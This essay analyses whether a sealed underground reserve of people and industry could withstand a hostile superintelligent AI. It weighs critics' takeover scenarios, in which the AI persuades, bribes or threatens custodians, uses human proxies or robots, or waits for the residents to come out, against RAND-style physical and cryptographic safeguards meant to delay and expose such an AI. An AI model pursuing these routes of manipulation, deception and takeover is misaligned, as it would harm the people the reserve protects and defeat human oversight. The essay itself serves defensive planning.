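# Whether physical isolation can protect a reserve of people and industry from a superintelligent AI

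## What an isolated reserve is and what it is meant to protect

An isolated reserve is a group of people, with equipment, supplies and recorded knowledge, that a society keeps apart from computer networks and ordinary trade so that the society can rebuild after a catastrophe. Most writing on such reserves concerns nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid strikes. Using a reserve to recover would be harder if humanity had lost control of an artificial intelligence that was working against it.

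Suppose a government equips a disused mine far from any city. Two hundred people live there with lathes and milling machines, spare motors and bearings, seed, enough fuel for several years, and printed manuals on well-drilling, antibiotics and steelmaking. The mine has no cable or radio link to the outside. If a hostile AI takes control of the world above, the residents stay underground until they have a chance to bring their tools and skills back to the surface.

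Critics think such an AI would win over or bribe someone inside, reach the site with robots or hired people, or wait for the residents to come out. Defenders reply that the mine still makes the AI's task harder and gives everyone else time. The disagreement is partly about words, because "isolated", "protect" and "AI" can each mean several things, and a claim that is true under one meaning can be false under another.

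### Four kinds of isolation

A site can cut off network connections, physical access, outside messages and outside supplies, and it can cut off any one of these without the others.

| Isolation from | What it takes | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | An air gap: no network connection of any sort between the site's systems and the outside | Hacking and spying from a distance | Whatever people carry in, say or do |
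| Physical access | Distance, rock, guards, a secret location | Theft, sabotage and assault by people or machines | People who already live inside |
| Outside messages | No calls, letters, broadcasts or talkative visitors | Persuasion, bribes, threats, false news | The residents' own doubts, and their ignorance of conditions outside |
| Outside supplies | Home-grown food, a private power source, a repair shop | Siege, tampered goods, the tracing of deliveries | Breakdown of anything the site cannot make |

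An air gap alone gives little protection against an AI that can talk to people, because residents can still receive messages from outside without using the reserve's computers, for example by reading a newspaper or phoning a sister. The resident may be a custodian, meaning anyone inside the reserve, or with authority over it, who could open, disable or reveal it. The sister may be a proxy, meaning a person or organisation outside the reserve that acts for the AI, knowingly or not.

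The four kinds of isolation can also conflict, as the most detailed design in the literature shows. The philosopher Karim Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, proposed permanently staffed underground refuges of about 150 people, with decades of provisions and a small nuclear reactor. The residents could seal the door from inside, and the state would keep the location secret. Because few people would agree to spend their lives there, the state would replace the crew every year or so with citizens drafted at random, like jurors. Each rotation would bring in people who had spent years in the outside world and release others who knew the refuge's location. Jebari prescribes a few weeks of quarantine for new arrivals, which would catch many infections but would not reveal whether a recruit had promised to help someone outside.

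Jebari also suggests a temporary lock that closes automatically on some sign of global catastrophe, perhaps a crash in the world's stock markets. The lock would need data from outside, and an AI able to influence that data could close the door or keep it from closing. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, also want residents to monitor the outside world so that they know when to leave. This makes sense if the catastrophe is a volcanic eruption, but an AI that can forge what the instruments pick up could use any of them to send messages to the residents.

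Jebari took the idea of a refuge from engineering, where designers use several barriers to prevent an accident and try to make them independent, so that if one fails the others still hold. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event defeats several safeguards at once. Jebari also suggests requiring a majority of residents to agree before the door opens. This rule would stop one bribed resident from opening it, but a single argument that convinced most residents would defeat the rule, the wall and the secrecy together.

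### The AI on the outside

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers and humanity want. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, including persuasion and planning. These properties are separate, and a misaligned AI may be dangerous without being superintelligent. Holden Karnofsky argued in the Cold Takes essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and control more resources than they do, and could win if they coordinated. A reserve that could hold out against such AIs might still fall to a superintelligence, so evidence about one threat only partly applies to the other.

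Loss of control has no agreed definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice, as cited in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but doesn't specify whether they could regain that ability.

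The chance of regaining control matters most for a reserve. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed competing definitions of loss of control and sorted the outcomes by how many people they harm and how hard they are to stop. The mildest class, "deviation", covers harms that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps with great sacrifice. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, and the standard example is human extinction. A reserve is of little use in cases of deviation, and it has by definition failed if humans go extinct. It is meant to stop some bounded losses of control from becoming strict.

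*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can also lose control without any AI taking it, if an AI disrupts enough of what society runs on. This would be better for the people in the mine than an AI takeover. They would come up into a wrecked economy, but nobody would be looking for them.

Most research on dangerous AI studies how to confine the AI, whereas an isolated reserve shuts people and goods away from an AI that is free outside. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Ross Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes the field of AI control as trying to control unaligned systems in a digital environment, and notes that little work addresses what to do about systems already operating outside human control. Developers who confine an AI choose what it sees, read what it writes, and can switch it off. The residents of a reserve cannot switch off the AI outside, which can choose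 when to approach and try again after a failure.

The residents have one advantage over developers who confine an AI, which is that a reserve can in principle stay silent for years and still be worth having at the end. The developers have to leave some channel open because the AI is useless to them if they can't get answers from it.

### What "protects" can mean

By the strictest standard, a reserve protects its people and industry only if nobody ever breaches it. Few real safeguards meet that standard against a patient human adversary. Showing that a superintelligence could eventually get in would prove only that the reserve fails this strictest standard.

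A weaker claim is that the reserve lasts for some stated time. That depends on the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a reserve still intact is lost. A site that holds for five years is enough if the danger outside passes in three years, but not if it takes thirty.

The reserve may also make a takeover harder. An AI that has to find the mine, watch it and plan around it uses resources and takes risks that it would otherwise avoid, even if it wins in the end. Gruetzemacher expects resilience measures in general to have a similar effect, because a system weighing a takeover faces more uncertainty when societies can absorb the shock and hit back. The AI will only take reserves into account if it knows, or at least suspects, that they exist, which is hard to reconcile with keeping them secret. A government could perhaps announce that it has reserves but hide their locations.

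Finally, the reserve may be usable for recovery afterwards. Thick walls help only with survival, so an unbreached reserve can still fail at recovery. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) describes building a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then have advantages that let them help civilization recover when others could not.

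The third part is hard to satisfy with two hundred people and a machine shop. Beckstead quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 2008 that a group of a hundred could not keep modern industry going and might not even manage to live by farming. He advised stocking a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and the tools they use, because modern machines would soon break and modern books would describe work that nobody could do. Jebari instead asked for solar cells, hydroponics, 3D printers and practical manuals, so that survivors could skip some of the stages of rebuilding.

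Manuals may preserve less know-how than Jebari hoped. The journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the skill was never written down. Lee was arguing about what AIs would lack without people, but the same problem applies to manuals stored in a mine. This is a reason to staff a reserve with working machinists and chemists, and to give them things to make while they wait.

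### Three levels of opponent

Lee's example comes from *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation between Lee and Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR. Their dispute matters a good deal for reserves. In January 2026, Cotra had proposed a milestone she called a completely self-sufficient AI population. It consists of AI systems and the power plants, chip factories, mines and robots that keep them running, and the AIs could go on copying themselves indefinitely even if every human died. Cotra observed that AIs that killed everyone before that point "would be taking themselves down with us".

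An out-of-control AI can stand in three positions relative to that milestone.

A dependent AI still needs human labour and human-run infrastructure, for example to mend its power lines and build its chips. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and hold it while still dependent on people, so dependence does not make an AI harmless. But a dependent AI has to act through proxies to do anything at the mouth of the mine, and it has a strong reason to keep a working human population alive.

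A partly independent AI has some machines of its own but still needs people for much physical work. Cotra expects a period like this, with many robots in use and uncertainty about how replaceable the remaining humans are. Cotra suggested that the AI might need only a few thousand people alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would need far more, possibly tens of millions, because the awkward last one percent of each job is scattered across the planet. If the AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be there.

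A self-sufficient AI can maintain and expand its own power supply, factories and robots without people. It can send machines to places where it once had to send hired people, and it would still have everything it needs if every human died. Ajeya Cotra describes a further stage, well past self-sufficiency, at which humans would be worse than useless in any physical contest and every country would rely on a fully automated military.

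Forecasts of when the last level might arrive differ widely. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never arrives. Both based their forecasts largely on robots. Cotra leans towards thinking that robots are held back by their brains, which could improve fast, while Lee thinks they are held back by their hands, batteries and repair costs, which he expects to improve slowly.

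The AI's level of self-sufficiency affects both how much a reserve is worth and how hard it is to defend. The mine is easiest to defend against an AI that still depends on people, but in that case billions of people are probably still alive outside it and humanity has other ways to recover. If the AI is self-sufficient and wants people gone, the residents might be the only survivors, and they would face an opponent with few limits on what it can send against them. The level can also change. Cotra notes that an AI could manipulate or coerce people into building the infrastructure that frees it from them, so a reserve that isolates itself from a dependent AI may face a self-sufficient one ten years later.

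### From disaster refuges to loss-of-control planning

The literature on refuges hardly dealt with an opponent like a superintelligent AI. It focused on blast, fallout, infection and hunger. In a 2007 paper that Beckstead quotes, Jason Matheny discussed Hanson's argument that a refuge housing as few as 100 people would improve humanity's odds, and noted that fewer than 100 founders first populated the Americas. Baum and colleagues' ideal was "surface-independence", meaning that a refuge underground, underwater or in space would not rely on the Earth's surface. They and Jebari recommended secrecy, but as protection against desperate or hostile survivors.

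Beckstead reviewed the list of proposed catastrophes and was mostly pessimistic that a refuge would help. Some would do too little damage for a refuge to matter. Others would do too much, and he put runaway AI in this "overkill" group, along with alien invasion, because such a powerful hostile force would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. His argument, which takes up only a couple of sentences, is persuasive for a self-sufficient AI bent on extinction, but it doesn't cover one that still needs human workers, such as electricians. Beckstead did not ask what an AI would need from people or for how long.

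In *Islands as refuges for surviving*, Alexey Turchin and Brian Green responded to the general pessimism by arguing that even a one percent gain in the chance of survival is worth considering, especially while nobody has a usable idea of how large some of the bigger risks are, including unsafe AI. This is a fair reason to study refuges, but it does not show that a refuge would raise the chance of surviving an AI by one percent.

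The planning literature of 2025 and 2026 focuses on the AI and mostly omits refuges. Stix and colleagues wrote a playbook for governments on limiting where AI systems run and what they may access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs up to a fifth level, at which corrective measures no longer work, and predicts that loss of control will be gradual. This is a problem for any reserve that plans to seal itself when a warning comes, because there may be no clear moment to give one.

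Gruetzemacher comes closest to giving a reserve a purpose. His plan for stopping a rogue AI targets the data centres, networks, robots, factories and power it runs on. In the worst cases, governments would black out their own countries, which would be catastrophic for the people who live there. He wants food, medicines and backup power stockpiled beforehand so that leaders dare to give the order. A community that already lives without the grid would cope with such a blackout better than most.

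He also argues that defenders do not need to outsmart a superintelligence if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. Rock and distance are roughly limits of that sort, but the judgement of the people inside the reserve is not. Gruetzemacher counts manipulating humans among the attacks that would remain after engineers had blocked the more reliable ones.

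## The argument that isolation fails

Critics of reserves expect the mine to fall even if every resident turns out to be incorruptible, because the AI has other ways to get at it. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and various forum writers have each supplied parts of this argument, mostly while writing about something else. Put together, it goes like this:

1. The AI wants to destroy or capture the reserve, or at least to stop it from rebuilding anything.
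2. The AI knows where the reserve is, or can find out.
3. If people or messages can get in, the AI can persuade, bribe or threaten a custodian into opening, disabling or revealing the reserve.
4. If they can't get in, the AI can still send robots or hired people to break in.
5. If the walls hold, the reserve will eventually run short of something, or its residents will want to leave, and the AI can catch them at reconnection.
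6. The AI can afford to wait for that.
7. Only one of the three routes (corruption, force or reconnection) has to work, so sooner or later the reserve fails.

### Who holds which parts

Step 3 draws most on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom warned that the guards who keep an AI confined are a weakness because "human beings are not secure systems". He wrote that an escaped AI could act on the physical world by taking over robots and automated laboratories, persuading people to serve as its "legs and hands", or making money online and spending it on services and influence. He thought a single pliable accomplice would probably be enough to complete the hidden stage of a takeover.

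Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they argue that an AI could get outside help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking people, much as crime bosses have run their businesses from prison. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users demanded it back, although the model hadn't been trying to recruit them. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI to get hold of robots by hacking or social engineering, unless companies hand them over first.

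*The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 introduction to extinction risk, states steps 1 and 7 most clearly. Yudkowsky and Soares both reviewed it. It argues that people threaten a superintelligence because they could build a second one with different goals. It also argues that the AI would hide its intentions until it could strike decisively. The AI could prepare many takeover attempts at once, and "only one of them needs to work".

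The most absolute version of the argument comes from A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, who argues that no billionaire's bunker would survive because bunkers depend on stored supplies, outside manufacturers and hired staff. A. Nobody adds that an AI could leave any survivors alone until their technology decayed, and would then have no reason to spare them. The essay ends with ChatGPT agreeing, which does not strengthen the argument.

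### Whether the AI would bother

A. Nobody argues that even a risk of one in a hundred million is still a risk, so the AI would remove it. That can't be right as it stands. Finding and destroying a reserve has costs too, and an AI that spent without limit on every tiny risk would never get anything else done. A better version compares the two sides. An attack is worth making if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the reserve would eventually bring the AI down, *L* is what the AI would then lose, and *C* is the cost of the attack, including the chance that it backfires. If *L* is the AI's entire future, a very small *p* can justify a large *C*. So the conclusion mostly survives for an AI with plenty of machines to spare. It is much weaker for an AI that would have to expose itself to get at the mine.

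The forum post *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* argues instead that people threaten an AI only at the very start, and that once the AI has copied itself widely and stopped anyone from building a rival, it has no more reason to kill people than a god has to kill ants. A commenter replied that people kill ants all the time, and that survivors would need to be useful to the AI or take more resources to kill than they consume. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever for signs of a competing project.

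*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, from the explanatory site AISafety.info, reports a similar argument from a forecasting tournament. Some forecasters thought that an AI might ignore people in remote places because they would pose no threat. The article adds that this applies only if they don't start rebuilding civilization, and predicts that the side effects of the AI's industry would kill them anyway. A fishing village might meet that condition, but a reserve of two hundred people with milling machines and a steelmaking manual would not, because its purpose is to rebuild.

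Ryan Greenblatt gives less bleak estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all people die in expectation and human extinction is about 25 percent likely. He reasons partly that sparing people would use almost none of a powerful AI's resources, so even a tiny wish to keep them alive could be enough to stop its industry from wiping them out. But he doesn't think a tiny wish would restrain an AI that found killing useful for taking or keeping power. A reserve built to help humanity recover gives the AI that kind of reason to kill the people in it.

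### Finding the reserve and reaching its custodians

The AI has to know that the mine exists before it can bribe a custodian or send a robot. According to A. Nobody, if a single record of a hiding place exists anywhere, the AI will have it. This is a reasonable worry for a large government project, which would have contractors, a payroll, fuel deliveries and two hundred people who suddenly stopped using their phones. The claim is too strong for a record kept on a few sheets of paper in a locked cabinet. Timing also matters a good deal, because an AI in Bostrom's hidden stage might read a government's email for years before anyone thought of going offline.

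The AI needs much less knowledge to wait for reconnection than to use corruption or force. If it already controls the surface, the residents reveal themselves when they come out. Secrecy can therefore block both of those other routes, and one leaked document can reopen both, but secrecy does little to prevent reconnection. So the three routes are not independent chances for the AI, although step 7 seems to suggest they are.

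The AI cannot persuade people who receive nothing from it. Bostrom and MIRI both nearly concede this for the reverse case, in which people confine the AI. Bostrom's main objection to complete isolation is that the confined system would be "rather useless". MIRI accepts that burying a superintelligence with no network or human contact could in theory stop it from doing harm, but also objects that nobody would have a use for it. The legal scholar John Danaher, summarizing Bostrom for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, wrote that any dealings with a human would compromise the isolation.

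The AI could contact the people who live in or control a reserve while they are outside it. It might win over future residents before they move in, or persuade the minister with authority over the mine, who is a custodian even though she lives in the capital and can be reached by phone. The residents could agree to ignore all outside orders once the door is shut, but then they would also ignore a genuine all-clear. They couldn't safely rely on their own instruments either, because the AI might cause false readings. Bostrom makes a similar point about confined AIs, which might behave in whatever way would best sway an observer.

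An AI may need only one accomplice, but being able to find one somewhere on the internet does not mean it could easily turn a particular machinist in the mine. Bostrom retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which the AI needs at least one person, anywhere on the internet, whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into doing a small physical job. If one person in a million would go along with such a request, the AI would have five thousand to choose from among five billion internet users, but the chance of there being even one among two hundred residents would be about 0.02 percent. A superintelligence might persuade far more than one person in a million, and guards have given in during role-played trials with a human playing the AI.

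What the AI needs people to do also matters. One gullible stranger can receive a parcel, but forcing a guarded tunnel takes a group of people with equipment, and any of them might talk or back out. An AI might do better to have the police or army do it openly, if it can persuade a government that the people in the mine are dangerous.

### The trade-off between supply and contact

The best reason to think that closing one route opens another is the mine's need for supplies. If it admits nobody and buys nothing, it will run out of medicines, seals, fuel or some part that nobody thought to store. If it trades, its suppliers learn something about it, and any delivery could carry a message or a tampered part.

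Isolation can be partial. A reserve could collect steel and salt from an unmanned drop point once a decade without communicating with anyone. To exploit a delivery, the AI would have to know about the drop point and be ready on the right day. A. Nobody's picture of a billionaire who can't mend his own air filters also doesn't apply to a community of engineers with a machine shop. Engineers still can't make everything, but they can delay needing outside help.

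They could also farm with hand tools, as Robin Hanson advised. They might then need nothing from outside for generations, but they would be far less able to restart industry. Ideally, a reserve would have little outside contact, keep advanced technology, and last a long time. It can manage any two of these for a while, but all three would take a self-contained industrial economy, which two hundred people can't run.

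The same choice affects step 1. A farming settlement needs little contact and gives the AI little reason to attack. A reserve with chemical works and computer engineers gives the AI a much better reason to attack and needs more deliveries. The argument is therefore strongest against the reserves that would be most useful for recovery.

### Whether the AI can afford to wait

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the fullest case that an AI might delay an attack. He describes an AI that is effectively immortal, so it loses little by waiting. It gathers resources, earns trust and works its way into power grids, finance, health care and supply chains. After some decades, people depend on it too heavily to resist.

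Yampolskiy is describing an AI that has not yet taken over, and waiting is risky for such an AI. A rival company may release a stronger model with other goals, the AI's own developers may train a successor and retire it, or researchers may learn to detect its deception. MIRI's reason for expecting hostility also applies here, since an AI that fears people will build a competitor has a reason to act early. Bostrom's takeover scenario avoids this difficulty by assuming that the superintelligence has no peers yet. He does mention that an AI could be relaxed about replacement if it expects its successor to have similar goals.

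Step 6 needs a different sort of waiting, which comes after the AI has won, when its rivals are gone and only the mine is left. The residents are getting older and their machines are wearing out, while the AI is building more of its own. Delay therefore favors the AI unless its goals give it a strong reason to hurry. Greenblatt thinks some AIs might behave as if they were impatient, so that even a month's delay would matter to them. He adds that such AIs would be less likely to take over at all and more willing to make deals with people. But impatience would not necessarily help the residents, because an impatient AI might just break in sooner.

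This leaves a gap in the argument. An AI that has already won can probably wait safely, but it can probably also break in. An AI that still depends on human workers would find breaking in much harder, so it has more need to wait, but delay is also riskier for it.

### Which steps hold against which AI

The argument looks quite different at the three levels of self-sufficiency.

| Step | Dependent AI | Partly independent AI | Self-sufficient AI |
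|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It wants the reserve gone | Doubtful: it needs workers and has more urgent threats | Likely if the reserve could help its enemies | Likely if the reserve could ever build a rival AI |
| 2. It can find the reserve | Through records and informants | Also with some drones and sensors | Also by searching the ground itself |
| 3. It can corrupt custodians | Only through an open channel, but this is its best route | Only through an open channel | Only through an open channel, but it has other routes |
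| 4. It can break in | Only with people who agree or are deceived | With people and a few machines | Probably |
| 5. It can catch residents at reconnection | Doubtful: they may come out among friendly people | Depends on who controls the area | Probably |
| 6. It can afford to wait | Doubtful | Depends on its rivals | Yes, unless it is impatient or has rivals |

According to The Spectator, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the firmest critics, accept in their book that a new superintelligence would probably need humans to keep it working at first.

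It is unclear whether an AI that depends on people would be more or less likely to spare them. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because it would be harder for them to be sure of winning otherwise. He also notes that sparing people might help an AI keep human allies for a while.

### From "could" to "would"

Even if a superintelligence could in principle get past every defence, it might not get past this one before the residents had done something useful. Bostrom offered his scenarios as illustrations, and he expected a superintelligence to remake the Earth for its own purposes "in the absence of effective safety measures arranged by humans in advance". A reserve is arguably one of those measures. Because his conclusion assumes that there are no effective measures, it can't be used to show that a reserve would be ineffective.

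Some of the confidence in step 3 comes from definitions. Bostrom credits his imagined AI with "superpowers", and he expects the social manipulation superpower to enable it to talk its guards into releasing it. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, explains that a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI that skilled at manipulation could be expected to win over a custodian it can talk to, but the definition doesn't establish that any AI will be that skilled. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten likewise noted that most takeover scenarios assume an AI so far ahead of people that nobody can predict or outthink it in any domain.

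Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in the reading-group notes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't control how mice live.

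The argument may also prove too much. Every defence needs people to run it, some kind of barrier and upkeep, so steps 3 to 7 apply about as well to an army or a treaty as to a mine. MIRI would accept most of this. It thinks people can't expect to beat a misaligned superintelligence once it exists, so it wants an international halt to development and an "off switch" for frontier AI projects before anyone builds one. That position is consistent, but it is about superintelligence and has little to do with isolation. It doesn't help a government decide whether a reserve is a better purchase than stockpiled medicine or a plan for shutting down data centres. To single out reserves, a critic would have to show that they fail sooner than other measures or cost more for the same delay. The physical limits that Gruetzemacher wants defenders to rely on would count in the reserve's favour.

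### A shelter for the early period

A bunker may be worth having for a while even if it is no use against the AI itself. Fortune (2025), drawing on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any mental task a person can. Sutskever's reason was that governments everywhere would want the technology badly enough to put the scientists in danger.

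His bunker was meant to keep people out. Some commentators who consider it worthless against a hostile AGI grant that it might help against other threats for a short time early on. The same could be true of a reserve. While governments are still fighting over the technology, or the AI still needs human electricians, the people in the mine might sit out riots, blackouts or a war. The AI's three routes would also be at their weakest during this period.

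The length of that window depends on how quickly an AI could do without human workers. It could close within years if Cotra's forecast is right. If Lee's is right, an AI that took control soon would need people for decades, and the mine would have to last most of a working lifetime before it faced the opponent the critics have in mind.

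## The argument that isolation raises costs and buys time

Even if the AI eventually broke into the mine, the mine may still have been worth building if it lasted ten years, or if breaking in used up something the AI would rather have kept. Few people have made this case for a reserve in particular. The most developed version comes from researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, who write mainly about protecting infrastructure and information.

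Geist and Moon (2025), in the RAND working paper *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, looked for fundamental limits on artificial general intelligence. Building on that work, Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, identified limits from computation, information theory and the manipulation of the physical world, and suggested that engineers could base safeguards on them. They hypothesize that such safeguards might "deny, delay, and expose" a superintelligence's hostile actions even if they are imperfect.

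### Limits that bind any intelligence

Guessing a secret key is an example of a task limited by computation. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. A machine that tried 10^30 per second would need more than 10^39 years on average to find the right one, and intelligence doesn't speed up blind guessing. But a clever attacker would instead look for a flaw in the cipher, and for most ciphers mathematicians have never proved that there isn't one.

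Information theory sets firmer limits. No one can extract information from a signal that doesn't contain it. If only a little warm air reaches the surface from the mine, an AI might infer that people live there, but it can't learn the guards' schedule from the air.

Prediction has limits too. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* looks at chaotic systems, in which tiny uncertainties grow until they make the forecast useless. Better measurements help only a little. If errors double every day, for example, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by about ten days. Some uncertainty comes from thermal noise and quantum effects, and no observer can eliminate all of it. So an AI probably couldn't predict which day, eight years from now, a storm will flood the mine's entrance.

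Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replied that an AI could fall well short of omniscience and still have ample room to outdo people. One pointed out that human brains are enough to get people to the moon and keep them alive in Antarctica. Neither required forecasting every gust of wind. Similarly, an AI doesn't need to predict when the entrance will flood if it can leave a camera there.

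*10 quick takes about AGI* makes a similar criticism of complexity theory, the study of how the difficulty of a problem grows with its size. The theory's results mostly concern methods that solve every case of a problem exactly, which an AI rarely needs to do. An AI searching a country for a hidden mine doesn't have to find the shortest possible route past every candidate site. Encryption is a better example for the defenders, because its designers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case.

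Physical limits also don't keep an AI close to the human level. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* argues that the human brain is well short of the physical limit on efficient learning, partly because people spend so little of their lives in focused study. A limit therefore helps the mine only if it prevents the AI from getting something it needs.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

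Vermeer and Heitzenrater tell a story to show how defenders might use such limits. In it, Alice and Bob exchange a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. AIvan keeps gaining abilities, from finding stored keys up to inventing new physics, and each time Alice and Bob add a layer of protection. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment so that it leaks no radio signals, adopt encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and finally rely on a one-time pad.

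A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, which Alice and Bob use once and then destroy. Alice turns each letter into a number from 0 to 25, adds the matching number from the key, and subtracts 26 if the total goes over 25:

*c* = *m* + *k* (mod 26)

Here *m* is a letter of the message, *k* a letter of the key and *c* the letter she sends. Suppose AIvan intercepts five letters. One key would turn them into LEAVE and another into ENTER, and both keys were equally likely, so AIvan learns only the length of the message. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the answer isn't in what it intercepted.

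The pad protects the message only while it travels. Alice and Bob still have to share the key without anyone copying it, and they both know what the message says. AIvan's best remaining move is to get one of them to reveal it.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", meaning ways around a security protocol that don't require breaking it. They accept that an AI might use persuasion or deception in this way, but they think this would be risky for the AI. Persuasion may fail, and trying it makes detection more likely, because a guard who gets a strange offer can report it. They also suggest requiring several people to approve an action, or splitting a secret between them. How much that helps depends on whether the same argument would work on all of them.

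The all-clear is the most important message for the mine. The government could leave the residents a printed list of random five-letter groups, keep the only other copy in a safe in the capital, and agree to begin every genuine message with the next group on the list. An AI that has never seen the list would have about one chance in 12 million of guessing the right group, so the residents could ignore forged orders and still act on the real one.

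But the AI could still threaten the official who holds the key to the safe, or it might convince her that the danger had passed, so that she would send the correct code in good faith. With the list in place, the AI has to persuade her instead of relying on forgery, which is roughly what Vermeer and Heitzenrater want. Whether this is an improvement depends on how easily she can be persuaded.

### What delay and exposure are worth underground

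Any delay also gives the AI time to think. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another part of their book's online supplement, that digital minds running on 2025 hardware could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, the AI would do about 27 years of human thinking in a day, and a puzzle that would take a human expert a year might take it less than an hour.

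Physical work doesn't speed up in the same way. Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* argues that people improve products by trying designs, watching them fail and changing them, and that no amount of intelligence could simulate material objects well enough to replace this. The claim about simulation is probably too strong, since engineers already replace many physical tests with simulations. But an AI would still have to dig through two hundred metres of rock, though it could finish sooner by sending more machines, if it has them. To delay an AI, a reserve should therefore spend money on rock and distance before complicated locks.

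The value of the delay also depends on whether anyone can use it. If governments are still fighting the AI, another year might let them cut its power or build defences. If nobody outside is left to fight, the delay gives two hundred people another year underground. That year is worth having for them, but it brings recovery no closer unless conditions on the surface are changing in their favour.

The value of exposing an attack depends even more on whether someone can act on it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater say that delay and detection would give human defenders room to observe, respond and adapt. That argument fits a power company that can call for help when it notices an intruder, but the residents of the mine may have nobody to call. They could still block an inner tunnel or move to a second site. If there are several reserves, an attack on one could warn the others, provided they can communicate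 in a way the AI can't imitate.

Adapting is even harder once a reserve is sealed. A bank can replace its locks when researchers find a flaw in them, but the mine's defences stay roughly as they were on the day it closed, while the AI outside keeps learning. The RAND approach therefore suits a reserve best before it is sealed, when its designers can still invite outsiders to attack it and fix any flaws the attacks reveal.

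### From "impossible" to "extremely costly"

Gruetzemacher calls the RAND work foundational to his plan for dealing with a rogue AI. He divides losses of control into those where regaining control is "extremely costly" and those where it is "impossible". Governments can prepare a response to the first kind. No response will work once the second kind has begun, so he wants governments to identify those scenarios beforehand and change the conditions that would make regaining control impossible.

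Two of his examples are robots and large power systems, and they suggest how this might work. Robots would need regular cryptographic permission from human-controlled equipment to keep running, and their hardware would enforce this so that software couldn't override it. Large power systems would have a physical shutdown control that nobody could bypass by hacking alone, and restarting them would take two people with physical credentials. The AI would then have to fall back on less reliable attacks.

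Both measures would help protect the mine. If the AI sent commercial robots to the entrance, the robots would stop when their permission ran out. Neither measure would stop robots that a self-sufficient AI had built without the lock, so the protection is strongest against an AI that still has to use machines people made.

A reserve could change society's recovery from impossible to extremely difficult. For example, recovery may be impossible if nobody outside the AI's control knows how to run a power grid by hand, but forty engineers who do, sheltering in the mine with their tools, might make it possible. They would still have to deal with the AI before switching anything back on.

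The mine also has a practical advantage over most of Gruetzemacher's measures, because one government can fit it out without other countries' agreement. He thinks many of his measures might have limited effect unless countries adopted them worldwide. A robot lock that only one country requires, for example, does little if the AI can buy robots from another.

In working through his examples, Gruetzemacher assumes that systems that are secure now would also resist a potentially superintelligent AI. His plan rests on this assumption, for which he cites RAND's Vermeer and Heitzenrater, but they offered it as a hypothesis for others to test.

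### How well the hypothesis stands up

People have already got past many existing security safeguards. The Stuxnet malware crossed an air gap at an Iranian nuclear site, and even the best encryption fails if someone persuades the owner to reveal the password. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's full report nevertheless suggests that many existing safeguards against human spies might also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI. This is hard to believe of any safeguard that human spies have beaten, because a superintelligence should beat it sooner and more often.

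These failures don't refute the main hypothesis, which explicitly does not claim that a perfect defence is possible. A safeguard that fails one time in ten still stops nine attacks in ten. But the failures suggest that anyone who wants protection from a superintelligence will need better safeguards than those already in use.

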